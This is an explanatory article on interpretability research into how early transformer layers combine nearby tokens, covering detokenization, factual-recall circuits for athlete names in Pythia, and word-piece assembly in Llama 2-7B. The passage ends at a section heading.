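# How far back early transformer layers look: residual streams as functions of recent tokens

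## What the residual stream is and what the hypothesis claims

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) from the tokens before it. The model keeps one vector for each token. Each layer revises these vectors in turn, and the last layer produces the prediction. In the usual design, every layer, including the first, can read all the preceding text, but several groups of researchers have found that the early layers work mostly on a token and its close neighbours, and that text from further back comes in later. Researchers have not yet settled how far this holds, or in what sense.

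The example here is an invented sentence, "The statistics department held its annual dinner on Friday evening, and a Libertarian columnist asked Michael Jordan about taxes." *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) notes that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, splits "Libertarian" into two tokens, "Liber" and "tarian". The name "Michael Jordan" also takes two tokens. Most readers would think of the basketball player, but the mention of a statistics department makes Michael I. Jordan, the Berkeley statistician, more likely. If every other word and the comma count as one token each, "statistics" comes 17 tokens before "Jordan".

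### From tokens to states

The model first looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix, which holds one fixed vector for every entry in the vocabulary. In Pythia-70m, a small open model with six layers, the table has 50,304 entries, according to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026). GPT-2 also adds a vector that marks the token's position. From this point on, researchers call the vector at each position the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and writes to it by addition, and its output stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

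Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads copy information from earlier positions into the current one. Its MLP, a small network of neurons, transforms the vector at one position without looking at any other. Write $h_t^{(\ell)}$ for the state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, that is, the value of the residual stream at that point. With normalisation steps left out, and with notation close to that of *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026), one layer computes

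$$a_t = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_{n=1}^{H} W_O^{n} \sum_{s \le t} \alpha^{n}_{t,s}\, v^{n}_{s}, \qquad h_t^{(\ell)} = a_t + \mathrm{MLP}(a_t).$$

Here $n$ runs over the $H$ heads, $v^n_s$ is the vector that head $n$ would copy from position $s$, and $W_O^n$ is the matrix through which the head writes its result. The weights $\alpha$ settle how much the head takes from each position:

$$\alpha^{n}_{t,s} = \frac{\exp\left(q^{n}_t \cdot k^{n}_s / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{u \le t} \exp\left(q^{n}_t \cdot k^{n}_u / \sqrt{d}\right)}.$$

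The query $q_t$, the key $k_s$ and the value $v_s$ are linear functions of the states that enter the layer. The dimension of the query is $d$. A position gets a large weight when its key matches the query.

The range of the inner sum matters for locality. The sum covers every position up to and including $t$, and the causal mask excludes later ones. When the first layer processes "Jordan", the sum therefore includes "statistics" just as it includes "Michael". Elhage and colleagues showed that even one-layer transformers use this range. Their models learned rules of the form "A… BC", in which a head at token B attends to an earlier token A, possibly far back, and raises the probability that C comes next.

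Some models, such as the Pythia family, run attention and the MLP in parallel, so the MLP receives $h_t^{(\ell-1)}$ instead of $a_t$, as *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee et al., 2024) points out. The output of the first MLP in a Pythia model therefore depends only on the current token. The paper describes the whole first layer as a function of the current token only, but that cannot be literally right, because the first layer's attention heads already sum over all $s \le t$.

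The first layer can attend to distant text, but what it can retrieve is limited because each of its queries, keys and values is computed from a single token's embedding. A first-layer head at "Jordan" can retrieve "statistics" and "department" separately and blend them, but it cannot retrieve the phrase "statistics department", because the state at "department" does not contain the phrase until the first layer has finished. Blends of single tokens can still carry a lot of information about the text. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) approximates the joint output of a group of first-layer heads in GPT-2 Small with a linear summary of the surrounding text, and uses this to find hundreds of first-layer neurons that respond to high-level properties of that text.

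### Learned or built in

If early layers of an ordinary model favour nearby tokens, then, they must have learned to do so in training. GPT-2 is the clearest case because its position vectors are free parameters. Kamoda and colleagues analysed its first attention layer algebraically. They split each attention score into six terms, according to whether token identity or position contributes on the query and key sides, and computed the terms from the weights alone. One positional term rises steadily with the position of the token being attended to. Because the mask removes everything after $t$, the highest values always fall on the tokens just before it. A second positional term rises and falls but also peaks nearby, and once the softmax has turned the combined scores into weights, nearly all the weight is on nearby tokens. These computed weights matched attention on real text well for one of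 the two heads they show in detail. The other head mostly attended from each token to itself, because a strong preference for identical tokens outweighed the positional terms.

Other designs do build some locality in. ALiBi, a scheme for encoding position, lowers each attention score by a penalty proportional to distance. Rotary encoding, which Llama and Pythia use, is a harder case. It rotates each two-dimensional slice of the query and the key by an angle proportional to position, so that slice $b$ contributes to the score a term of the form

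$$A_b \cos\big(\omega_b (t-s) + \varphi_b\big),$$

where $\omega_b$ is fixed in advance and the amplitude $A_b$ and phase $\varphi_b$ depend on the query and the key. The fastest slice comes full circle in a little over six tokens; the slowest takes tens of thousands. Kamoda and colleagues suggest that attention to close tokens may simply follow from the design in models with ALiBi or rotary encoding. For rotary encoding the theory supports only a weak version of this. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) derives a decay with distance from the slowly rotating slices, but finds it much smaller than the decay from an explicit distance penalty, and finds that the causal mask works against it over several layers by favouring the earliest tokens. *LLM Biases* (2026) shows that in the general case the favoured distance depends on the amplitudes and phases, and need not be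 a short one.

A simpler reason to look to training is also that the encoding alone cannot explain why attention differs between layers. A model applies the same encoding in all its layers, but Lad and colleagues found that attention is strongly biased towards nearby tokens in early layers and grows less local with depth.

### Three claims that often run together

The word "de-tokenization" goes back to *Softmax Linear Units*, a 2022 study by Elhage, Hume and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic. They trained models with a modified activation function that made individual neurons easier to interpret, and looked at what neurons responded to in models of 16 to 64 layers. Many early neurons responded to words that the tokenizer had split. One fired on the "ing" of "Trend|ing", in effect turning two tokens into the word "Trending". Detokenization here means combining several tokens into one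 representation of the word or phrase they spell, and the claim is that early layers do a lot of it. For the example sentence, this claim predicts that the state at "tarian" soon comes to represent "Libertarian".

That claim does not limit early layers to using local context. The same study reports early neurons that fired on the word "die" only in German, only in Dutch or only in Afrikaans, and others that distinguished between the character "<" in Python, in chat logs and in XML. Identifying the language may take only a neighbouring word, but sometimes it takes a longer stretch of text. Elhage and colleagues called their picture of the layers "very preliminary". Lad and colleagues later made the link with locality explicit. They define detokenization, the first of their four stages of inference, as the stage in which the model integrates local context to turn raw tokens into coherent entities.

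The other two claims come from *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, December 2023), a series of five posts on how language models recall facts, using the sports of well-known athletes as a test case. Under the multi-token embedding hypothesis, a vector forms at the last token of an entity's name, and a linear readout can recover the entity's attributes from it. This vector depends little on the text before the name. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) traces part of this idea to Meng and colleagues (2022) and Geva and colleagues (2023), and explains why the vector would form at the last token. A model that reads from left to right cannot attach facts about Seattle to "Space" in "Space Needle", because the next word might have been "Jam" or "Station". Likewise, it cannot attach facts about Michael Jordan until it reaches "Jordan". If the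 hypothesis is right, the early-layer state at "Jordan" in the dinner example should be much the same as in a sentence about the Chicago Bulls, and any correction in favour of the statistician should come later.

In the fifth post, the Google DeepMind team proposed the stronger local-processing hypothesis, which holds that early layers, roughly the first 10 to 20 per cent, specialise in local processing, and that the model brings in context from more than about ten tokens back only in later layers. The early layers are roughly the first three to six of 32 in Pythia 2.8B, and the first one or two of 12 in GPT-2 Small. The post says the hypothesis goes beyond multi-token embeddings in two ways. It applies to all tokens, including "columnist" and "taxes" as well as "Jordan", and it rules out early layers doing long-range work alongside local processing, such as detecting the language of the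 text. The team still expected early layers to do some long-range processing, and after comparing states with and without the earlier text, they described the pattern as "soft specialisation".

One of these claims can be true when another is false. If early layers assemble "Libertarian" while some of their heads gather the topic of the whole paragraph, detokenization is true but local processing is false. The multi-token embedding hypothesis could hold for every famous name, but it does not cover commas. Early layers might also be strictly local while the lookup of facts about Jordan happens in the middle of the model. Showing that names are assembled early is therefore weak evidence for the general hypothesis, and finding a single early head that attends to distant tokens would not count against the other two claims.

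### Why distant text might have to wait

Google DeepMind's team found the hypothesis plausible because tokens are poor input until nearby ones have been combined. "Liber" could begin several words, and "tarian" ends "vegetarian" as well as "Libertarian". A first-layer head at "tarian" has to form its query from that fragment alone, so it can't select earlier text that bears on politics. After a layer or two has combined the tokens, the state represents the word, and a head can search the preceding text for something specific. Combining tokens also improves what a head retrieves, since "statistics department" is more useful to fetch as a unit than as two separate words.

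The argument is weaker for tokens that are already complete, such as commas and most common words. The model could begin long-range work on these immediately, and the Google DeepMind post offers this as one guess about why they turned out to be less local than word fragments. A head can also do some long-range tasks directly from the token embeddings, such as detecting that a token has occurred before or that a text is in Dutch. The argument therefore supports a tendency that is stronger for fragments and names than for other tokens.

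### What "depends on distant text" can mean

Saying that the state at "Jordan" after layer 3 depends on the word "statistics" could mean different things, and one can be true when another is false. It could mean that the information is present in the state, so that a probe, a simple classifier trained on many such states, could tell from this one that the dinner was for statisticians. It could mean that the distant text accounts for much of the state's variation. Or it could mean that later computation uses the information, so that removing it would change the model's later predictions.

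Google DeepMind's team suggest a rule of thumb for the amount of variation, based on the cosine of the angle between two states, one from the full text and one from a shortened version. The square of the cosine gives the fraction of the norm that the two states share. If a state carried 100 independent pieces of information of equal size, a cosine of 0.9 would mean that about 81 were shared. (This assumes that the other 19 are missing from the second state. If unrelated values had replaced them, 81 shared pieces would give a cosine of 0.81.) If distant text determined just one of the 100 pieces, the cosine would be at least 0.99, and the state would be almost entirely local by this measure. But a probe could still read that piece perfectly, and a later head could rely on it.

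A large change in the state may also mean very little. Models sometimes use an early full stop or line break as a resting position, where heads attend when they have nothing to fetch, and the state there has a very high norm. The Google DeepMind team suspect that cutting off the earlier text can turn an ordinary full stop into a resting position. The two states would then differ enormously, even if the missing text contributed no content to the original one.

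Lad and colleagues trained probes to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". The probes' accuracy rose through the early layers and peaked near the middle of the model. But when the researchers applied the model's output step to the middle states, a technique called the logit lens, the predictions were still highly uncertain. They interpret this to mean that the meanings are present by then but not yet used for prediction. However, the logit lens only shows what has reached the output, so a middle layer might already be using the word's meaning to compute something else.

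Probes test whether information can be decoded from the residual stream, and comparisons between full and truncated contexts measure its share of the state. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene, either by activation patching, which puts a vector from one run into another, or by ablation, which removes a component's output. Attention weights are the easiest thing to measure, but they don't directly answer any of these three questions, because a head can attend strongly to a position and copy almost nothing from it. Kamoda and colleagues cite a measurement in GPT-2 Medium where the first token's value vector was 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens.

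Each of these tests concerns a single position. If the early state at "Jordan" contained no information about the statistics department, the model could still get the dinner right, because a later token such as "taxes" can attend directly to "statistics" in any layer.

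## How a name of several tokens becomes one representation

Most of what researchers know about how early layers combine tokens comes from studying names. "Jordan" could refer to a country, a river or many different people, and a first name before it helps only if the model moves information about that first name to the position of "Jordan". Researchers have had models complete factual sentences about, for example, which city a building is in or which sport an athlete plays, and traced where the answer comes from. They first looked for where a model stores facts, and only later tested whether the text before the name matters.

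### Tracing a fact to the end of the name

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked which internal states a model needs in order to complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that runs the model three times. The clean run processes the prompt normally and saves every state. The corrupted run adds random noise to the embeddings of the name's tokens, so that the model usually loses the answer. The final run adds the same noise but puts back one clean state, at position $t$ and layer $\ell$. If $P$, $P_*$ and $P_{*,(t,\ell)}$ are the probabilities of the right answer in these runs, then

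$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h_t^{(\ell)} = P_{*,(t,\ell)} - P_*.$$

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the clean layer 15 state at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 of those points. When they restored the outputs of MLPs and attention separately, the MLPs at this position recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6.

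The position makes sense if the model assembles the name there. Restoring the embedding of "Needle" leaves "Space" noisy, so a single state can bring back the answer only if it already reflects most of the name. A further test showed that the early states matter because later MLPs process them. When the MLPs at that position were frozen at their corrupted values, clean states from the lowest layers lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it.

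These experiments were not designed to test context, and the Space Needle prompt has no earlier text to remove. But in the same paper, Meng and colleagues needed a vector that represented the subject wherever it appeared, so that they could edit a fact about it. They noted that the state at the end of a name varies with the tokens before it, so they averaged an MLP's activations over 50 random prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens. The name was still recognisable across these prefixes.

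### What accumulates at the last name token

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, examined what that state contains. They took about 1,200 prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J, and kept only those the model completed correctly. They read each state with the logit lens and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. Their measure, the attributes rate, is the share of these tokens that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. For "Iron Man", the tokens read from the state at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Ultron", "Stark" and "armor".

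In GPT-2 XL, the average of a name's token embeddings had an attributes rate of about 4 per cent. At the last name token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent, well above the rate at the first name token or the token after the name. Geva and colleagues call this process subject enrichment. To find its source, they zeroed the updates from either the MLPs or attention at the last name token, over ten consecutive layers. Zeroing the early MLP updates lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88 per cent, while zeroing the attention updates lowered it by less than 30 per cent.

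To test when the rest of the model uses the result, they blocked the last token of the prompt from attending to the name, in windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention in earlier layers to the words outside the name, which specify what kind of fact to recall, cut it by 35 to 45 per cent. Information about the question therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject. In 68.2 per cent of prompts, the output of at least one attention layer at that position already had the model's final answer as its top token. When the researchers gave these layers an early version of the subject's state, the figure fell by up to half, so the later heads depend on the enrichment.

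Geva and colleagues point out that information may have moved before the window in which attention is blocked. The logit lens is also least reliable in the early layers. It is puzzling that cancelling attention has only a small effect, because "Space" can reach "Needle" only through attention. One possible reason is that the attributes rate is a loose measure. The last token of a name may suggest many related words by itself, and a list of words can score well without identifying the right person.

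Other studies found a larger role for early attention. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found that the earliest attention layers in GPT-J have a strong causal effect at the last token of a name, and interpreted this as the model grouping the name's tokens into a unit. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in models based on Qwen, early attention at this position contributes more to recall than the MLPs do. The relative contributions of attention and the MLPs therefore vary between models.

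The position is more stable. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied causal tracing to four models and found an early site at the last name token in all of them, carried mainly by MLPs. Two of the four, LLaDA and Dream, can attend in both directions, which casts doubt on the idea that the site is at the last name token only because the model processes text from left to right. Dream started from the weights of Qwen, a left-to-right model, and may have inherited the pattern, but that doesn't explain why LLaDA shows it too.

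### The athlete circuit in Pythia

In the second post of the *Fact Finding* series, a Google DeepMind team took a much narrower task and looked for the smallest part of a model that could still do it. The model was Pythia 2.8B, whose 32 layers the team counts from 0, and the task was to name the sport of each of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives the wording of the prompts. Each began with "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". A second line named a different athlete each time, as in "Fact: Phil Simms plays the sport of", and the model had to fill in the sport. The team chose golf for the example so that it would not favour any of the three possible answers.

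To trace where the answer came from, they replaced each component's output at the last token of the prompt, one at a time, with its output from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, and let the change reach only the model's output step. Few components had much effect. The six attention heads with the largest effects mostly attended to the last token of the athlete's name, or else to a resting position such as the line break. Since these heads push the output directly towards the correct sport, the state at the end of the name must already contain the sport.

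The most important head was L16H20 (head 20 in layer 16), about halfway up the model. From the last token of the prompt, it reads the sport from the athlete's name and writes it towards the output. At the name itself, it also attends to its own position and writes out the sport again, where later heads such as L21H9 read it. *Summing Up The Facts* (2024) describes this last stage of recall more generally as a sum of contributions from heads that extract attributes of the subject, heads that respond to the kind of fact requested, heads that do both, and MLPs.

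A head that always attends to one position acts on the state there as a fixed linear map. The team could therefore replace everything after this point with a simple score for each sport $k$,

$$\text{score}_k = u_k^{\top}\, W_{OV}\,(h - \bar h),$$

where $h$ is the state at the last name token, $\bar h$ is the average of such states, $W_{OV}$ is the matrix through which L16H20 reads and writes, and $u_k$ is the output vector for the word "baseball", "basketball" or "football". The highest score gives the answer. The whole model got every athlete right, and this readout got 98 per cent right. No training went into it, since its directions come from the model's own weights, so it could not have learned the athletes' sports from examples.

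The same readout was already right for about 90 per cent of athletes when applied after layer 6, about a fifth of the way up, and its accuracy had largely levelled off by layer 8. MLPs 8, 11 and 13 still have a clear effect on the answer, but the team think they mostly amplify a signal for the sport that earlier layers have already produced. The choice of layer 6 as the end of the lookup is partly a convenience, because accuracy rose fairly steadily as they included more layers, with diminishing returns after about layer 5.

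Next, the team separated the gathering of tokens from the lookup. When they replaced the outputs of all attention heads from layer 2 onwards with their averages, accuracy fell only slightly. Ablating the attention of layer 0 or layer 1 made accuracy collapse. So the first two layers combine the name's tokens at the last one, and the later MLPs can then find the sport from that position alone.

### Two lookup tables

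For names of exactly two tokens, the team reduced the gathering step to a sum. Because MLP 0 in Pythia depends only on the current token, a second embedding table could replace it. The researchers also fixed the attention weights of layers 0 and 1 at their averages over all the names, and replaced the output of MLP 1 with its average. With normalisation left out, the state at the surname before layer 2 is then

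$$h(x, y) \approx F(x) + L(y) + c,$$

$$L(y) = E(y) + M_0(y), \qquad F(x) = A_0\,E(x) + A_1\big(E(x) + M_0(x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the first name, $y$ is the surname, $E$ is the embedding, and $M_0$ is the output of MLP 0. The matrix $A_\ell$ adds up what the heads of layer $\ell$ copy from the first name, each weighted by its average attention from surname to first name. The constant $c$ comes from a special token that marks the start of the text.

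$F$ and $L$ are lookup tables, each with one vector for every token in the vocabulary. Because the tables are different, "Duncan" has one vector as a first name and another as a surname, so later layers can tell the two apart. But the sum has no term for the pair of names. It encodes that the first name is Michael and that the surname is Jordan, and MLPs 2 to 6 then turn this into the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball.

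| What remains of the model | Athletes classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Full prompt, linear readout in place of layer 16 onwards | 98% |
| Full prompt, linear readout after layer 6 | about 90% |
| Name alone, no varying attention from layer 2, readout after layer 15 | 94% |
| The same, readout after layer 6 | 85% |
| The same with MLP 1 also averaged out, readout after layer 15 | 90% |
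| The same with MLP 1 also averaged out, readout after layer 6 | 81% |

The accuracies depend on what replaces the missing parts. The Google DeepMind team used averages. When Miller and colleagues instead used values from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, accuracy fell to 0 per cent. Guessing among three sports would give 33 per cent, so the replaced parts were evidently carrying the other athlete's sport to the output and outweighing the circuit. Miller and colleagues do not think this refutes the original claim, because the Google DeepMind team was trying to find where recall happens, not to list every component that contributes. But the 94 per cent figure measures only how well the circuit works when the rest of the model is neutral.

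### The name without its context

In the prompt, a sentence about a golfer comes before "Phil Simms". The model might look up Simms's sport because it does this for every athlete's name, or because the golf sentence made sport relevant. Only the first explanation fits the multi-token embedding hypothesis. The words after the name, "plays the sport of", cannot trigger the lookup at "Simms", because the causal mask prevents the state there from depending on later tokens.

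Google DeepMind's team therefore gave the model only the start token and the name, and applied the readout from L16H20 to the state at the last name token. Accuracy fell a little, but the readout could still identify the sport of most athletes from an early layer. The team included the start token because models often give the first token of a text a very large state, which the athlete's first name would otherwise have received.

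This is a strict test of locality in one respect, because the bare-name prompt removes all the text before the name, while the local-processing hypothesis allows early layers to use about ten preceding tokens. For these athletes, the lookup needs almost none of the removed text. If the early layers had relied on the golf sentence to determine what to look up, accuracy should have fallen much further.

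But the readout depends on very little of the state. Pythia 2.8B's residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, and a choice among three sports depends on only two differences between scores, so the golf sentence could have changed much of the rest without affecting any answer. The test shows that information about the sport is present without context, but not that the two states are alike. It also doesn't rule out a role for the sentence in later layers. The team guesses that the golf example prompts the model to answer with a sport and raises the scores of all sports together. They noticed that without an example, the model put a lot of probability on "his" or "her" as the next word.

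### What the early MLPs compute

In a third post, Google DeepMind tried to explain how MLPs 2 to 6 get from the two tokens to the sport. The lookup is hard to explain because it cannot be linear. A linear map that gives basketball for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan will also tend to give basketball for "Michael Duncan".

The simplest solution would be neurons that each detect a combination of tokens, such as "Michael" followed by "Jordan", and directly write out everything the model has learned about that person. To save space, each neuron could serve many athletes and each athlete could have many neurons. The team expected three consequences of this arrangement and found none of them. The MLPs would work side by side, but cutting the connections between them lowered performance, especially for connections from MLP 2. The same neurons would matter for every fact about a person, but across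 nine facts about Michael Jordan the importance of a neuron for one fact said almost nothing about its importance for another. (The years of his NBA draft and of an Olympic Games were a partial exception.)

The remaining prediction was that the neurons feeding L16H20 would do the combining themselves. To check it, the team measured how far a value responds to two tokens together beyond what each contributes alone:

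$$\mathbb{E}[A \wedge B] - \mathbb{E}[\neg A \wedge B] - \mathbb{E}[A \wedge \neg B] + \mathbb{E}[\neg A \wedge \neg B].$$

$A$ means that the first name is Michael and $B$ that the surname is Jordan, and each term is the average value over names of that kind. The result is zero if the effects of the two tokens add up, and positive if the neuron responds to the combination. By this measure, the activation functions of the neurons that feed directly into L16H20 accounted for only about 23 per cent of the effect in the median case, because earlier neurons had done much of the combining.

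The team found only partial support for its other idea, that the first few MLPs scramble each name into a vector unlike that of any other name, as a hash function does, and that later MLPs attach facts to the result. MLPs 2 to 6 do break up the sum of first name and surname considerably more than the same layers with shuffled weights. But pure scrambling would leave the athlete's sport unreadable until the lookup began, and the team found no point where the lookup began. A probe trained to predict the sport was already right for about 50 per cent of athletes on the summed tokens, and its accuracy rose fairly smoothly through the layers, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. Known names also produced larger MLP outputs than unknown ones as early as MLP 1, although scrambling should treat them alike.

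They did find one neuron in layer 5 that responds more to baseball players than to others. Averaging it out raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responded to unrelated words in Wikipedia text and explained only part of the lookup. The team concluded that they had mostly failed to explain the mechanism. In a later comment on his and his colleagues' opening post, Nanda called the results "fairly negative" but still rated the circuit analysis among the studies of factual recall he trusts most.

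The researchers could establish which tokens and layers the lookup needs without knowing what each neuron does, so the failure has limited bearing on how far back early layers look. The failure does rule out the idea that the model turns a name into a representation of a person in a single layer. Even for a two-token name, this takes several layers after the model has combined the tokens.

### From Wales to Diana

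Athletes with two-token names are the easy case, because the first name is always one token back. The Google DeepMind team did not work out the sum for longer names, and the model processes some of those differently. In a five-token name, the first four tokens may be enough to identify the athlete, and L16H20 sometimes attends to an earlier token of the name.

Patchscopes, a method that Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes a state from one run of a model and inserts it into a different prompt, which leads the model to describe in words what the state represents. They applied it to the token "Wales" in a longer name, "Diana, Princess of Wales". With states from the lowest layers, the model described a country. With states from higher layers, it described the title Princess of Wales, and after about six layers it described Diana herself.

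If each word and the comma count as one token, "Princess" is two tokens before "Wales" and "Diana" is four. The descriptions therefore include the title first and then the person, as one would expect if early layers extend their reach a few tokens at a time. Both words are well within ten tokens of "Wales". The early reading of "Wales" as a country shows that a state can be misleading before it includes information from neighbouring tokens.

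However, this sequence shows when the model can describe the person, which may be later than when the tokens arrive. In the athlete circuit, both name tokens had reached the last position by layer 2, but the sport became easy to read only several layers later. "Diana" might likewise have reached "Wales" early and become describable only after the MLPs had processed it. The method also relies on the model to put the state into words, and the model could name the title's most famous holder even if the state contained only the title.

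### Names that need their context

The team started with several thousand athletes and kept those for whom Pythia gave the correct sport a probability above one half. They needed a threshold because a model that guessed at random would be right about a third of the time, and its lucky guesses would count as recalled facts. But the selection leaves out athletes the model has learned less well, for whom the surrounding text might help more. The 98 and 94 per cent figures describe the recall of facts the model has learned well.

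The experiments also compared only one prefix, a sentence about golf, with no prefix, so they don't show what an opposing context would do. A prompt about a statistics department might change the state at "Jordan" in a way that the Tiger Woods sentence does not. Sport is also a convenient attribute to test because it has only three possible answers, each one token long. The team expected similar mechanisms for other simple facts about entities but did not test them, and thought that multi-step recall might work differently.

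The hypothesis makes its riskiest prediction about namesakes, as in the dinner example. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote about the two Michael Jordans. They guess that the model either ignores the less famous one or looks up a combined representation of both, which later layers sort out from context. They also expect models to add further context to their representations of names in general, so that the multi-token embedding is a starting point. Both guesses about namesakes are compatible with an early lookup that uses only the name, but the athlete experiments test neither. A test would need to keep the name the same, change the text before it from basketball to statistics, and find the layer at which the states at "Jordan" begin to differ.

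## How early layers assemble word pieces

Researchers who study names have no standard for what the state at "Jordan" should look like after the model combines the name's two tokens. Common words provide a standard because researchers can give them to the model whole or in pieces. The tokenizer normally encodes "table" as a single token, but a researcher can feed in "ta" and "ble" instead and compare the state at "ble" with the state for the whole word. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used this comparison in a series of patching experiments and traced the assembly of words to single components in single layers.

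### A reference for the assembled word

Most of their experiments use Llama 2-7B, whose 32 layers they count from 0, so that layer 1 is the second. They collected 8,933 English words that this model encodes as one token, split them artificially, and gave the model only a start token and the pieces. Their measure of success, canonicity, is the cosine between two states late in the model:

$$c = \cos\left(h^{(30)}_{\text{last piece}},\; h^{(30)}_{\text{whole word}}\right).$$

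They chose layer 30 because the last layer reshapes the state to predict the next token. The split "ad|vanced", where the bar marks the token boundary, has high canonicity, and the model continues it much as it continues the whole word, with tokens such as "technology". After "advance|d" it predicts "raft" or "iet", as if the "d" began "draft" or "diet". The model's top prediction matched its prediction for the whole word 78 per cent of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24 per cent of the time in the lowest fifth.

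Canonicity compares the model with itself, so a low score doesn't prove that the model has failed to capture the meaning. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that base and instruction-tuned models both capture the meaning of words split in unusual ways, but only instruction-tuned models continue such text fluently. A state so close to the output may therefore partly reflect difficulty continuing the text.

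### Pairs of words that share a token

To separate the work of attention from that of the MLPs, Busigin and Pinter paired splits that share one token. In each pair, the model reconstructs one word well and the other badly, and their canonicities differ by at least 0.30. For example, they paired "po|or" (canonicity 0.91) with "err|or" (0.48).

Both splits end in "or", so the last position has the same embedding in each, and an MLP given only that embedding would compute the same output. If the states at "or" differ, the difference must come from "po" or "err" through attention. The researchers ran the model on "err|or" and replaced one vector at "or", the output of layer 1's attention, with the corresponding vector from the "po|or" run. The rest of the run continued as usual, and later heads could still attend to "err". By layer 30, the state at "or" resembled the word "poor" more than the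 word "error".

They express the size of such effects as

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}},$$

where each $c$ is the similarity to the whole word from the successful run (here "poor"). Over 6,409 pairs with the same last token, patching layer 1's attention output closed 53 per cent of the gap, more than any other single component. Patches in layer 0 had no effect, although its heads can also read the earlier piece, and attention in later layers added little.

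The other pairs share their first token, as in "fo|lder" (0.94) and "fo|od" (0.51). Attention copies nearly the same thing in both runs of these pairs, with an average cosine of 0.95 between the two layer 1 attention outputs, against 0.74 for words that begin differently. Over 6,254 pairs, patching the attention output closed only 1 per cent of the gap, while patching the layer 1 MLP output closed 53 per cent. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention brings in the earlier piece and the MLP combines it with the last one.

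The MLP result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The MLP output from "fo|lder" also carries the identity of "lder", so the patch would have some effect even if the MLP did not combine the pieces. Pairs with the same final piece are more informative, because their MLP outputs can differ only through information that attention has brought in. In those pairs, patching a single MLP closed at most 28 per cent of the gap, in layer 2, and patching later MLPs closed less.

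The patches also changed the model's predictions. With the layer 1 attention patch, the model's top prediction matched its prediction for the successful word in 27.6 per cent of cases, up from 3.5 per cent without it. Patching in an attention output from an unrelated word gave 3.9 per cent. Unpatched successful splits reached 60.4 per cent, so replacing one vector in the second layer closed about two-fifths of the gap.

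### Pieces, words and compounds

To test whether attention in layer 1 brings in the previous token even when the two tokens don't belong together, Busigin and Pinter applied the same patch to 1,000 control sequences of two ordinary words, such as "the cat" and "a cat". These sequences have no single-token form, so the researchers measured similarity to the unpatched source run instead. The patch closed 6.2 per cent of the gap for ordinary pairs and 50.8 per cent for split words.

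So information about the word just before "cat" reaches "cat" mostly by some other route, probably in later layers. This is a stronger kind of locality than the local-processing hypothesis claims.

Compounds seem to behave more like split words than like the control words, which need no combining. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) took a prompt about a hot dog in Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, and replaced states with those from a prompt about a cold dog. In layer 2, replacing the state at "dog" changed the continuation from food to "panting heavily". Replacing the state at "hot" never had an effect, because attention in layer 0 had already copied the word to "dog". A head in layer 5 then passed the compound on to the next word, "was", and by layer 20 replacing the state at "dog" had no effect. This is a single prompt, but it suggests that early layers combine two tokens when they form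 a unit, even if each is a word by itself.

### What attention passes on

In Llama 2-7B, three heads in layer 1 account for most of this effect. Patching head 27 alone closed 17 per cent of the gap, and patching it together with heads 24 and 28 closed 39 per cent. Nearly all the effect came from the value vectors at the first piece, and replacing the queries, keys or attention patterns changed almost nothing. So the heads attend to "po" and "err" in much the same way but copy different information from each.

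These heads copy information that only slightly resembles the whole word. The cosine between their output and the word's embedding averages 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. Busigin and Pinter describe this output as a small nudge towards the word, and say the MLP needs it to assemble the word. When they set the output of layer 1's MLP to zero at the last piece, canonicity fell from 0.95 to 0.78. Removing layer 0's MLP lowered it by a similar amount, but removing any single MLP after layer 3 left it above 0.93.

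Counting heads can make attention to recent tokens look more localised than it is. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) split a model's attention weights into smaller components and found a pair in layer 1, one query component and one key component, that spans several heads. Removing the pair destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly or moderately. One head in that layer attended to the previous token most clearly, but it was far from the only one that did.

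### Longer words

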